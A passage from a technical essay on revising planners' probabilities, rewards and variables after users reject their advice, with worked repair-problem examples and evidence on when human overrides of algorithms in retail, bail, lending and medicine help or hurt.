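$$\sum_{s,a,s'} N(s,a,s')\,\big(T(s' \mid s,a) - \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)\big)^2$$

where $N$ counts how often each transition occurred and $\hat{T}$ is the estimate from the data alone. In every state that the expert visited, the actions the expert took must beat the others by at least a chosen amount $\varepsilon$, and they must be within $\varepsilon$ of each other.

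These constraints are not convex either. The program makes them linear by fixing the later policy and the values of later states, solves the problem, then checks the constraints again under the new model's optimal policy. If any fail, it adds constraints based on that policy and solves again. This check would have caught the mistake with the warranty.

The program changes the probability with less data behind it more. Suppose the log holds 10 immediate replacements and 100 replacements after a test, with success rates equal to the model's $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.9$. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the program raises $p$ to 0.752 and lowers $q$ only to 0.885. If the log instead holds 100 immediate replacements and no tests, and the designer's guess of 0.9 replaces the missing data, the program leaves $p$ unchanged and lowers $q$ to 0.733. The revised model then treats tests as less useful than the designer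 thought because the technician never runs them.

That is a fair inference about a good technician, but hard to correct if wrong. When a designer raises $p$, the planner starts to recommend immediate replacement, and the designer can soon tell from the log whether the new figure is too high. But when a designer lowers $q$, the planner stops recommending the test, so the log no longer gets the data needed to tell whether the figure is too low. The designer would have to request a few tests to find out.

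Benac and colleagues tried their method on a grid of 25 squares and on ten random worlds with 15 states each. They then gave each planner new rewards without changing its transition function. A transition function that is right for the right reasons should still give good advice when the goals change. The table compares it with an estimate from the data alone:

| Measure | Grid, data only | Grid, with expert's choices | Random worlds, data only | Random worlds, with expert's choices |
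|---|---|---|---|---|
| States with a near-best recommendation | 37% | 65% | 43% | 76% |
| The same, with new rewards | 39% | 51% | 46% | 50% |
| Distance from the true transition function | 141 | 137 | 111 | 102 |

The expert's choices improved the advice a great deal but made the transition function only slightly more accurate, and in the random worlds most of the improvement in advice disappeared when the rewards changed. The program mainly learned what to recommend for the original goals. A designer who revises a success rate to fit a technician's rejection should expect a similar result, and shouldn't use the new rate in a planner with different rewards until the log supports it.

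The simulated data also suited the method. The researchers included every near-best action in each state they covered, so any action missing from the data was worse. In a real log, an action may be missing only because the technician had few chances to try it. An explicit rejection is clearer because the technician names both the better action and the worse one.

On hospital records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, the method recommended 100% of the time an action that clinicians had used, compared with 52% for the estimate from data alone. The constraints require this agreement, so the 100% figure is evidence only that the program enforces them. The true effects of the treatments remain unknown.

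Besides computing a single estimate, Benac and colleagues sample a range of transition functions that all satisfy the constraints. A designer could compare these samples to see which recommendations the expert's choices determine and which still vary. For a data set from the small grid, the sampling took about four hours, while the single estimate took a third of a second.

### Revising both functions together

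In a real dispute, both the probabilities and the rewards may be in doubt. Khan left the task of revising both together for later work, and was unsure whether it would still be possible to solve for one part at a time with the rewards included.

Revising the rewards as well looks manageable. With the transition function and the later policy fixed, action values are linear in the rewards, so a linear program for the rewards could follow the programs for the probabilities. The difficulty is deciding whether to explain a rejection by the rewards or by the probabilities, since a change to either could close any gap between two actions. A program that maximises the margin would also make the rewards as large as it was allowed to.

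*Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings* (2023), an earlier version of the work by Benac and colleagues, describes a 2016 method by Herman and colleagues that estimates rewards and dynamics together by following a gradient. Benac and colleagues adapted it, with the rewards known, to compare with their own method. The adapted method gave near-best recommendations as often as theirs on the grid, but less often in the random worlds (54% against 76%). It also took about two minutes on the grid and violated about three constraints per data set, because it treats the expert's choices as probable instead of certain.

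Benac and colleagues' own joint version adds the squared distance between the new rewards and a prior guess to the quantity the program minimises. On the grid, the guess was 10 points for the goal and 0 everywhere else. The true rewards also included a 5-point penalty for certain squares and a small penalty for every move. Over 20 data sets, the joint version earned almost as much as the version given the true rewards (115.4 against 115.7). But the prior already included the goal, the most important reward on the map, and the researchers don't report how close the learned rewards came to the true ones.

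Adding the two distances together also mixes units. In the repair problem, if only $p$ and the cost of the test can change and the log has 100 immediate replacements, this method raises $p$ by 0.115 and the cost by 0.77 points. If all the rewards are multiplied by ten, which doesn't affect any recommendation, the method raises $p$ by 0.166 and barely changes the cost. The diagnosis of the dispute therefore depends on the scale the designer chose for the rewards.

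Dividing each change by the uncertainty about that number removes the problem. With ten records, the standard error of $p$ is about 0.155, which corresponds to a 2.3-point change in action value. If the designer's guess of 2 for the cost could easily be off by a point, the least surprising joint revision is $p = 0.74$ and a cost of 2.4. With 100 records, the standard error is 0.049, and the revision becomes $p = 0.66$ and a cost of 3.6. The more data there is on the success rate, the more of the disagreement the method assigns to the technician's preferences.

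This seems the right default when the technician can't answer any more questions. But it always changes both numbers, even though only one may have been wrong. If the technician thinks that immediate replacement works 80% of the time and minds the test no more than the model assumes, both new numbers are wrong, and the planner will skip tests on other machines where the technician wants them. Asking whether the technician would run a free test takes one question and would reveal more than any weighting of the two changes.

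## When no change of numbers will do: missing variables and policy patches

Revising a probability or a reward changes a number already in the model. Most of the students who still rejected the Waterloo course planner's advice after an explanation based their objections on factors the model didn't include, such as their career plans.

Suppose the planner recommends Databases over Computer Graphics because students with a certain record pass Databases 90% of the time and Graphics 80% of the time, and a pass is worth 10 points. One student wants to make video games and chooses Graphics. The designer can satisfy the feedback constraint by raising the model's pass rate for Graphics to 90%, or by adding a point to the reward for taking it. Either change makes the planner rate Graphics as highly as Databases for every student with the same record, including one who wants to work in a bank.

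If the future banker insists on Databases, the two answers conflict. With $G$ and $D$ for the action values of the two courses and $m$ for the margin, they require

$$G \ge D + m \quad \text{and} \quad D \ge G + m$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $0 \ge 2m$, so no positive margin is possible. Khan and colleagues' algorithm for revising probabilities counts a margin of zero as agreement, so it would make the two courses tie and report that the model fits both students. The next student would then get an arbitrary recommendation. A program that penalizes constraint violations instead of forbidding them would usually fit whichever group of students is larger.

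The designer should therefore require a positive margin. If two trustworthy answers then rank the same two actions differently in the same state, no probabilities or rewards can fit both, and the model must lack something that distinguishes the two cases. But this conflict appears only after the second student objects, and until then an incorrect pass rate fits all the feedback.

### Detecting an objection the model cannot express

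A robot that learns from physical corrections can get a warning that its model lacks a variable from a single objection, because a push contains more information than a choice between two options. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies a robot arm that carries a cup while a person pushes it to correct its path. The robot scores a path by adding up weighted features, such as the cup's distance from the table. If a person pushes the arm away from her body, and the robot has no feature for distance from people, the push may also lower the cup. An ordinary learning method will then treat the push as evidence that she wants the cup closer to the table.

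Bobu and colleagues' method compares the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the known feature by the same amount. Someone who wanted the cup lower would push straight down. If she pushed mostly sideways, she spent a lot of effort for a small change in height, so height probably wasn't her concern. With $u$ for her push, $u^{*}$ for the smallest equivalent push and $k$ for the number of joints, the confidence estimate is

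$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\,\big(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^{*}\rVert^2\big)}$$

For an arm with seven joints and a push of squared size 1, the estimate is 35 if the smallest equivalent push has squared size 0.9, and about 3.9 if it has squared size 0.1. The robot then updates its weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\, w\, \big(\Phi_{\text{pushed}} - \Phi_{\text{planned}}\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the total of each feature along a path, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $w$ depends on how probable it is that the push concerned a known feature. The usual method is the special case in which $w$ is always 1. When $w$ is 0, the robot learns nothing from the push.

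To find out which estimates are typical, the researchers recorded 12 people who each corrected the cup's height, its angle or its distance from the person. They then computed what the estimates would have been if the robot had known about different subsets of these features. The estimates were significantly higher when the robot knew the feature the person was correcting. Pushes about unknown features still noticeably changed the known ones, which is how the ordinary method learns incorrectly from them.

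In a second experiment, 12 participants corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the new method kept its path significantly closer to the desired one than the ordinary method did. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they didn't think the robot completed or understood the task better. This is expected, because a robot that ignores a correction about the cup's angle still holds the cup at the wrong angle. Most of the participants had technical backgrounds, and the types of correction resembled those in the recorded data, so the estimates may be less reliable with other people and tasks.

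*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to complete demonstrations. The robot keeps a joint probability distribution over the weights and the confidence value. It raises a flag if, for every possible set of weights, the most probable confidence value is below a threshold. In one test, the robot's model included only speed, the table and a laptop, and a simulated person demonstrated a path that kept the cup away from the person's body. The probability spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest confidence values. When a real person gave a slightly clumsy demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot still inferred the right weights, with moderately high confidence.

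After flagging a correction, the robot can stop and ask for clarification, or discard the correction and carry on. Discarding it may be sensible for a moving arm, but an advisory system would lose an objection that could have shown the designer what to add. A student's choice between two courses also has no equivalent of wasted effort, so the planner could instead ask the student for a complete plan of electives, which is closer to a demonstration, and check whether any weighting of the known goals would make that plan nearly optimal.

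Bobu and colleagues warn that missing variables are harder to detect in richer models, since a model with many features can often explain an unfamiliar objection fairly well and treat what it can't explain as noise. For example, if the course planner had a separate reward for every course, it could explain the would-be game developer's choice perfectly without any information about careers.

Some recent systems ask about a feature when they are uncertain about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look at how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations. A feature varies little when the person cares about it and has demonstrated it well, so one that varies widely may need more teaching. The robot names the features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. In simulation and with a real robot arm, the robot recovered the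 intended rewards significantly better with these requests than with random ones. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses such doubts to choose which pairs of behaviours a person should compare. Its method assumes that the robot already has a list of candidate features, so it would not add a feature missing from that list.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) summarises Feature Expansive Reward Learning, a method that lets a person add a feature. To teach a robot not to carry things over a laptop, the person moves its arm several times from above the laptop to somewhere safe. A neural network then learns a quantity that falls along each movement. The method suits features that a person can show by moving an arm, but a student can't demonstrate a career plan this way.

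### Adding variables on an expert's advice

A person can introduce a missing variable directly by describing it. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that chooses grain and fertiliser for a barley farm. One year the crops come out deformed, and a neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. Without this explanation, the program could plant barley for decades and not discover fungicide. To use the explanation, it needs a new variable for the fungus, a new action and a revised reward function.

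Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, apply the idea to MDPs. A program learns by acting, and an expert who knows the true model occasionally comments. The expert comments only if all of the following hold:

- More than a set number of steps have passed since the last comment (10 in the experiments).
- The program's results fall short of the best possible by more than the expert's tolerance, or the task has gone on too long without ending.
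- Another action would have been better than the one the program just took.

The expert's comment amounts to "in the last step, it would have been better to do this than that". If the comment names an action the program didn't have, the program adds it and starts learning its effects. The expert doesn't comment on mistakes within the tolerance, so silence doesn't mean that the program's actions are good.

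The comment also doesn't specify what was special about the last step. The program provisionally assumes that the advice applies whenever the variables it knows about have the same values as they did when the advice was given. Suppose a course adviser recommends Graphics over Databases for one student, and later the reverse for another with the same record. The program's two assumptions contradict each other, so it asks the adviser which variable differed between the two cases. The adviser answers "career plan", and the program adds that variable. It drops its provisional assumptions but keeps the weaker conclusion that each piece of advice was right in some state that matched its observations.

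A reward can also expose a missing variable. If two outcomes have the same values for every known variable but earn different rewards, no function of those variables can fit both. The program then asks what else affects the reward. In the barley example, the answer might be that the farmer also cares about bad publicity. The 2018 version allows the expert at most one new term per message, because the number of possible dependencies between variables grows faster than exponentially as variables are added.

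Enlarging the model raises the question of what to do with past data, since nobody recorded the new variable. Innes and Lascarides discard the individual records and turn what the program had learned from them into a starting point for the larger model. Let $\text{par}$ be a possible set of parents for some variable, $D$ the old data and $Z$ the new variable. The new starting probabilities are

$$P'(\text{par}) = \begin{cases} (1-\rho)\, P(\text{par} \mid D) & \text{if } Z \text{ is not in par} \\ \rho\, P(\text{par without } Z \mid D) & \text{if } Z \text{ is in par} \end{cases}$$

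With $\rho = 0.1$, as in their experiments, the program assigns a 10% probability to $Z$ mattering and leaves the relative plausibility of everything else unchanged.

The program carries over the old probabilities as a few imaginary cases, five in the experiments. In the repair problem, suppose the technician has explained that a visible crack makes immediate replacement more likely to succeed. Cracked and uncracked parts then each start with 2.5 imaginary replacements at the old success rate of 0.6. If nine of the next ten replacements of cracked parts succeed, the estimate for them becomes $(9 + 1.5)/(10 + 2.5) = 0.84$. That is above the 0.767 at which immediate replacement beats the test, so the planner now recommends immediate replacement for cracked parts, as the technician does. The estimate for uncracked parts stays at 0.6, so the planner still recommends the test for them. If the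 old 0.6 came from hundreds of repairs, using only five imaginary cases discards most of that evidence, but using hundreds would make the program very slow to learn about cracks.

Innes and Lascarides tested the program on two standard problems. In the first, a robot has to fetch coffee, preferably without getting wet. The program started with one of the four actions and one of the six variables, and learned optimal behaviour with the expert's help. The second was a factory problem with 14 actions, 14 variables and 774,144 combinations of state and action. The program started with four actions and one variable, and again learned optimal behaviour. In both problems it learned faster than a version that reset its model after each discovery. With a more tolerant expert, the coffee robot never learned that it could pick up an umbrella, which made its final policy slightly worse.

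They also prove that the program's long-run shortfall will not exceed the expert's tolerance if every variable matters to the optimal policy. The proof and the experiments rely on an infallible expert who knows the complete model. If a human adviser gave contradictory advice by mistake, the program could add an irrelevant variable after asking what differed between the two cases. The program also explored by acting randomly 10% of the time, which advisory software can't do.

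### Patching the policy instead

Adding a variable to the model requires defining it, collecting its value from users and estimating its effects. A policy patch avoids this work by changing the recommended action in certain states without changing the transition or reward functions.

*Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) lets people patch a program that plays a clone of the video game *Super Mario Bros.* The user pauses the game at a bad decision and asks why the program chose its action, or why it didn't choose another. The answer is a template sentence that gives the most relevant features of the situation, how safe the action is and the short-term goal. The user then corrects the program by editing that sentence with menus. For example, the program ran into enemies when there were coins overhead, so a user could change the action to "jump right" and the goal to "kill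 an enemy".

The program trains in a small environment that has the features the user selected. It begins with the user's action, then mostly follows its old policy, with some random moves that become more frequent each time it fails. It is rewarded only for reaching the user's goal. After three successes, the program computes a new policy and copies it to every state with the selected features. This took between 5 and 30 seconds.

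Thirteen people without expertise in reinforcement learning tried the system on a level with three deliberate traps. Twelve got the program to finish the level, and fixing the three faults took about 25 minutes on average. The researchers also tried adjusting the rewards and retraining, which produced eight new programs that took between 3 and 7 hours each. Two still had all three faults, and the other six still had only the collisions under coins. The researchers think that an inaccurate transition model caused the collisions and that wrong rewards caused the other faults. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, since the right reward adjustment may not have been among the eight.

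Only eight of the 13 users made all the changes they wanted. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi explain that the others were limited partly by the features the program used to describe the game. A patch must specify where it applies using variables the model already has. A patch that recommends Graphics to students with a certain record would also give the future banker the wrong advice.

Even when the model has the necessary variable, patches and revisions still behave differently in situations the user never mentioned. Suppose the repair model has a variable for cracks. One designer adds a patch requiring immediate replacement of cracked parts, and another revises the model by raising the success rate for cracked parts to 0.84. In the revised model, immediate replacement is then worth 7.6 points and testing is worth 6.5, so both planners recommend replacement. If a new instrument reduces the points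 deducted for testing from 2 to 0.5, testing is worth 8, and the revised planner switches to the test. The patched planner continues to recommend immediate replacement until someone notices the problem.

A patch can also leave earlier decisions inconsistent. Suppose the owner could sell a machine with a cracked part for 7 points instead of repairing it. The revised planner recommends repair because its value for the machine is 7.6. The patched planner still uses the old model's value of 6.5 and recommends selling. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi partly deal with this by adding a tenth of the patch's values to the program's overall value function, but the patch's values count only the user's chosen goal, so they aren't on the same scale as the overall function.

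The patched planner can't justify its advice either. The test is still the better action in its model, so no sufficient explanation for immediate replacement exists. The next technician to ask for reasons would learn only that a colleague had disagreed.

A patch limits any mistake to the cases it covers. Raising the cost of the test spoiled the advice for the second machine, but a patch for the first machine would not have changed that advice. A patch is therefore a good temporary measure when the designer doesn't yet know the cause of an objection, as long as the designer records the user's reason and removes the patch once the model is right. Patches need supervision as they accumulate, because those with contradictory goals can cause unwanted behaviour in similar states. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi suggest letting users choose whether a patch applies everywhere or only in one place.

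### Language-model planners

Planners built on language models can store objections as text. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that keep a profile of each user's preferences and use it when choosing actions. Such a system could record a student's career plan without a designer adding a variable. But unlike a variable in an MDP, the profile has no probabilities attached that anyone could check against records.

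*How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can revise a user's request after the user has judged some plans. A typical planner turns the request into a list of conditions, such as restaurants rated at least 3.8, and searches for a plan that meets all of them. People often accept exceptions they didn't think to mention. A traveller might take a restaurant rated 3.4 if a meal costs \$25 but not if it costs \$60, and still pay \$60 for one rated 3.9. A minimum rating and a maximum price can't capture this, because any pair of limits that allows the two acceptable restaurants also allows the \$60 one rated 3.4. The planner needs a different form of condition, such as "rated at least 3.8, or at least 3.3 if meals cost under \$30".

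Zhang and colleagues built 88 travel tasks and 87 shopping tasks, each with a simulated user who has hidden, fixed preferences. Each user's request left out a trade-off that the user would accept. A language model could first ask the user questions or show plans for the user to accept or reject, with ten units of feedback in total. It then submitted revised conditions, from which a separate planner produced a plan. In a check with 20 people, the majority choice matched the simulated user's in 11 of 12 scenarios, and the vote was tied in the other.

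In the travel tasks, the planner produced an acceptable plan 12% of the time with the original conditions and 55% of the time when the researchers added the one missing trade-off. Fourteen combinations of language models and agent software reached between 10% and 47%. They spent about three quarters of their actions asking questions or checking plans themselves, and a tenth showing plans to the user.

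The researchers then limited one model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, to a single way of working at a time. The first two columns of figures give more weight to plans that the user would clearly accept or clearly reject:

| How the model revised the conditions | Share of acceptable plans allowed | Share of allowed plans that were acceptable | Final plan accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 0.8% | 12.5% | 12% |
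| Asked about preferences | 9.6% | 14.7% | 22% |
| Checked plans without the user | 22.9% | 6.9% | 19% |
| Showed plans that broke the conditions | 43.6% | 14.2% | 35% |
| Guessed a trade-off and tested it with pairs of plans | 28.6% | 14.6% | 26% |
| Researchers added the trade-off | 53.8% | 26.5% | 55% |

Showing plans worked better than asking questions, probably because people find it easier to judge a particular plan than to state a general rule. A single judgement doubled the acceptance rate, and the gains stopped after about four judgements. But the same model did about as well when it was free to choose its own methods (31% to 36%). Showing plans mainly helped the model allow more of the acceptable plans, and it still allowed many that the user would reject. Even when instructed to look for trade-offs, it found a meaningful one in only 28 of the 88 tasks.

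Zhang and colleagues also describe two tests from 2026, DiscoverLLM and AdaPlanBench. In DiscoverLLM, simulated users form clearer intentions as the model shows them options, and asking them questions fails when they don't yet know what they want. AdaPlanBench tests planning under constraints that arrive along the way. Both score the final result, so they can't show whether a failure came from a bad revision or a bad planner.

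The simulated users in the travel and shopping tasks have fixed preferences, and each request has only one hidden trade-off. The researchers also scored each revision on the same options the model had seen. So a condition that happens to separate good restaurants from bad ones in one city would score as well as the traveller's real preference, but it could fail in the next city.

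## When the user is wrong, biased or hostile

Khan's algorithm treats the expert's choice as correct, and his thesis takes a rejected explanation as a sign of a deficient model. Staff in shops, courts, banks and hospitals often override an algorithm's advice, and researchers have checked the results, so there is some evidence on whether these assumptions hold. This evidence is indirect, because few of these people had read a full explanation first.

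### How often overrides improve on the advice

An American car parts retailer used software to recommend products for its stores to stop stocking. Its buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes an experiment in which the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The trial ran for 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

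The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. Kesavan and Kushwaha think this is because the software has no sales history for new products, while buyers hear from suppliers about early demand. Most car parts have long been on the market, so the losses outweighed the gains. Revising the system after every override would have made it worse for most parts, but ignoring every override would have missed what buyers knew about new ones.

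Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested a way to get better objections. They randomly assigned 553 workers at a Chinese vending-machine company to one of three rules for changing the software's restocking decisions. Some workers couldn't override the software, some could do so freely, and the rest could reduce the recommended stock of at most two products per machine. Free overrides cut inventory by 1.95% but cut sales by 1.19%. Limited overrides cut inventory by 1.28% without harming sales, because workers chose better products to override. An advisory system could ask users to contest only the recommendations they feel surest are wrong.

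The quality of overrides also varies greatly between people. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studied bail judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of those to detain high-risk ones, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the study compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges. About 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides no better than random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than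 the algorithm.

In a survey, the better judges said they focused on facts the algorithm didn't use, such as substance abuse, while the weaker ones appeared to put more weight on demographic factors, including race. The weaker judges also became stricter after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent felony while on release. Their release rate for other, unrelated defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points.

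The closest evidence on explaining before accepting objections comes from lending. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which some loan officers saw the main reasons for an algorithm's recommendation. Seeing the reasons barely changed how often they disagreed, but it made their overrides more selective and more often right. The officers did best when they overrode recommendations whose stated reasons contradicted each other, and worse when they disagreed too often. This supports the Waterloo group's approach of explaining first, though Lu gives no figures in the interview.

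Two other studies of financial staff suggest that the value of human judgment depends on the conditions. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) found that giving a human banker the final say over AI-generated investment advice didn't reduce the quality of the advice. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that loan officers in small-business lending added more to profits when they collected information the model lacked, and less when they were tired, distrusted algorithms or had interests that differed from the lender's.

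Doctors are fairly good at catching dangerous treatment advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 intensive-care doctors to choose drug doses for simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations and made a third of them dangerous, with extreme over- or underdoses. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the dangerous recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, so a rejection was 2.9 times as likely when the advice was dangerous. Rejections were a much stronger signal here than in the earlier experiment on one-off predictions, where the ratio was 1.48, but subtler errors would probably be harder to spot. The screen also showed explanations, including how much higher the recommended dose's action value was than those of the alternatives.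 The doctors didn't look at these explanations more when the advice was dangerous.

In diagnosis, clinicians who rejected an AI's suggestion were usually wrong. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, had 13 clinicians diagnose 100 images, first alone and three months later with an AI's suggestion. The AI was right on 95 of the images. In 104 cases, a clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's and the clinician then rejected its suggestion. The final diagnosis was right in 33 of these cases, so the AI was wrong in at least 32% of them, compared with 5% of all images. Expertise doesn't prevent such mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it.

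Overrides of medication warnings are even less informative, because the software issues so many warnings. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 68.2% of 496 overrides of drug-interaction warnings appropriate. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, reviewers judged only 29.4% of 289 overrides appropriate for warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys. Staff in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of medication alerts and recorded no reason for 37.7%, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. A planner that counted every override as a correction would mostly learn that people dismiss warnings.

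People may also reject advice because they want to protect their image. In an online experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) found that participants disregarded AI advice and performed worse because of how others might see them, even when others' opinions had no effect on their pay. Most of this evidence suggests that a rejection is a reason to check the model before deciding whether to change it.

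### Preferences recorded as facts

Suppose the technician agrees that a repair works 90% of the time after a test but hates testing because the equipment is heavy. An algorithm that treats the rewards as correct can satisfy the rejection only by changing a probability, for example by lowering the success rate after a test from 0.9 to 0.733. The planner then ranks immediate replacement as highly as the test, and the technician has no further reason to complain, but the model now understates how often repairs work after a test.

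The revision raised the predicted failure rate for tested machines from 10% to 26.7%, so everything else that uses this rate is now wrong too. A stockroom that orders spare parts to cover expected failures would order 2.7 times as many for these machines. If a failed repair loses 50 points instead of 5, and the owner could scrap the machine for 0, then testing and repairing it is actually worth 2 points. The revised model values this at −8 and recommends scrapping the machine.

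If a designer raised the risk estimates of the algorithm in the bail study until they agreed with the weaker judges, unrelated defendants would get higher estimates because of those judges' reaction to one violent case.

The remedy, though it has limits, is to estimate the transition function from observed outcomes and the reward function from people's judgements. The designer may then respond to a rejection by changing a reward or investigating a probability, but may change the probability only on the basis of recorded outcomes.

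Some outcomes, such as those of the new car parts, are too rare or too new to estimate reliably from the records alone. The designer can then count an expert's estimate as a few imaginary cases, as Innes and Lascarides do with old probabilities. Suppose the log has six successes in ten immediate replacements, and the technician believes that the rate is 80%. Counting that belief as ten imaginary replacements, eight of them successful, gives an estimate of $(6+8)/(10+10) = 0.7$. If 60 of the next 100 replacements succeed, the estimate falls to $(66+8)/(110+10) \approx 0.62$. The technician's belief affects the estimate less as real cases accumulate.

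Records can also be misleading, because people's decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. If technicians replace a part immediately only when they see a crack, and this succeeds 90% of the time, the log will show a 90% success rate for immediate replacement. A planner with no variable for cracks will then recommend it for uncracked parts too, where it usually fails. Angelova and colleagues had the same problem with detained defendants and had to develop special methods for it.

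If people's judgements decide the rewards, someone must also decide whose judgements count. The technician carries the heavy equipment, but the owner pays for a failed repair, and a technician's rejection is little evidence of the owner's costs. Some judgements, such as the weight a judge gives to a defendant's race, shouldn't enter a reward function at all.

### Weighing feedback from fallible people

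Khan includes a way to allow for mistaken experts in the part of his thesis on Bayesian networks. He separates the feedback constraint that the expert's choice implies from the constraint that is really true, and links the two with a pair of error rates. The false-negative rate, $\delta_{FN}$, is the chance that the expert's feedback misses a true constraint. The false-positive rate, $\delta_{FP}$, is the chance that it implies a false one. If $h$ is the probability that a constraint is true before the expert gives any feedback, Bayes' rule gives the probability afterwards:

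$$\Pr(\text{true} \mid \text{feedback}) = \frac{(1-\delta_{FN})\,h}{(1-\delta_{FN})\,h + \delta_{FP}\,(1-h)}$$

In Festor and colleagues' simulation, the doctors' rates were $1-\delta_{FN} = 0.83$ and $\delta_{FP} = 0.29$. At these rates, if a planner is wrong one time in ten, a rejection by one doctor raises the chance that it is wrong from 10% to 24%. Rejections by two doctors who judge independently raise it to 48%, and by three to 72%, so it takes three to make an error more likely than not.

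Khan's strict constraint gives zero probability to any model that contradicts the expert, but he also offers a softer version. It gives a probability of $(\pi+1)/2$, where $\pi$ measures how much the model agrees with the expert and is negative when it disagrees. For the two tests with impurities of 0.18 and 0.42, a model that agrees with the expert gets 0.62 and a model that disagrees by the same amount gets 0.38. The expert's choice then raises the odds of the first model over the second by a factor of 1.6, which enough test results can outweigh. His algorithm for MDPs has no error rates.

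Using one pair of rejection rates for everybody would fit the bail judges badly. Suppose one technician rejects 60% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones, while another rejects 40% of both. If the planner is wrong one time in ten, a rejection by the first technician raises the probability that the recommendation was wrong to 57%, while a rejection by the second leaves it at 10%. A system could estimate these rates from each person's earlier rejections, but only from cases where someone later learned which action was better.

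The noisily rational model, in which people are less likely to make serious mistakes than minor ones, also depends on an estimate of how reliable the person is. This estimate is a number $\beta$ that multiplies the action values, and a higher $\beta$ means that the person chooses the better action more reliably. The 8% chance that a technician who agreed with the repair model would still reject the test assumes that $\beta = 1$. If $\beta = 0.2$, the chance is 38%. The same rejection could therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on $\beta$, which the designer usually has to guess.

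Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that the noisily rational model is too simple. A realistic model, they say, has to be personal, contextual and dynamic, since feedback depends on who gives it and in what setting, and changes as people learn or tire. The weaker bail judges' errors after a violent case, for instance, all went in the same direction and lasted for several work periods. The noisily rational model would treat ten rejections from one judge in that time as ten separate pieces of evidence, when they could amount to a single mistake.

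B-Pref tests methods on simulated people who make systematic mistakes, skip comparisons or give too much weight to what they saw last. Lindner and El-Assady cite it as evidence that current methods perform much worse when their assumptions about people are wrong. But they note that B-Pref isn't based on human data, so it can't show which mistakes are common.

### Obeying a user or inferring what the user wants

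After a rejection, a system can do what the user asked in that case, or infer the user's preferences and act on them. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares these approaches for a robot that receives orders. If the person sometimes gives a mistaken order and the robot's model of the person is right, a robot that infers preferences can always do better than one that obeys.

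In the repair problem, suppose the model is right and the technician is noisily rational with $\beta = 1$. A system that always obeys the technician will skip the test by mistake 8% of the time and lose 2.5 points each time it does, an average of about 0.19 points per machine. A system that has learned the technician's preferences from many answers will recommend the test every time and lose nothing.

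The result can reverse when the model is wrong. Milli and colleagues found that inference degrades when the robot lacks a feature that the person cares about or misjudges how reliable the person is. Suppose again that half the parts have cracks, which only the technician can see. Immediate replacement is worth 8.5 points on a cracked part and −0.5 on any other, while testing is worth 6.5 on both. The technician will usually choose correctly, and a system that obeys will lose about 0.12 points per machine. A system without a variable for cracks will treat the technician's choices of immediate replacement, which occur 44% of the time, as noise and always recommend the test. It will lose 2 points on every cracked part, or 1 point per machine on average, about eight times as much as the system that obeys.

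Milli and colleagues suggest that robots should decide for themselves when to obey, but err on the side of obedience. For advisory software, accepting the user's choice in one case doesn't require changing the model. A technician can replace the part at once while the designer checks the success rates, and a mistake then affects only one machine.

### The same mathematics as an attack

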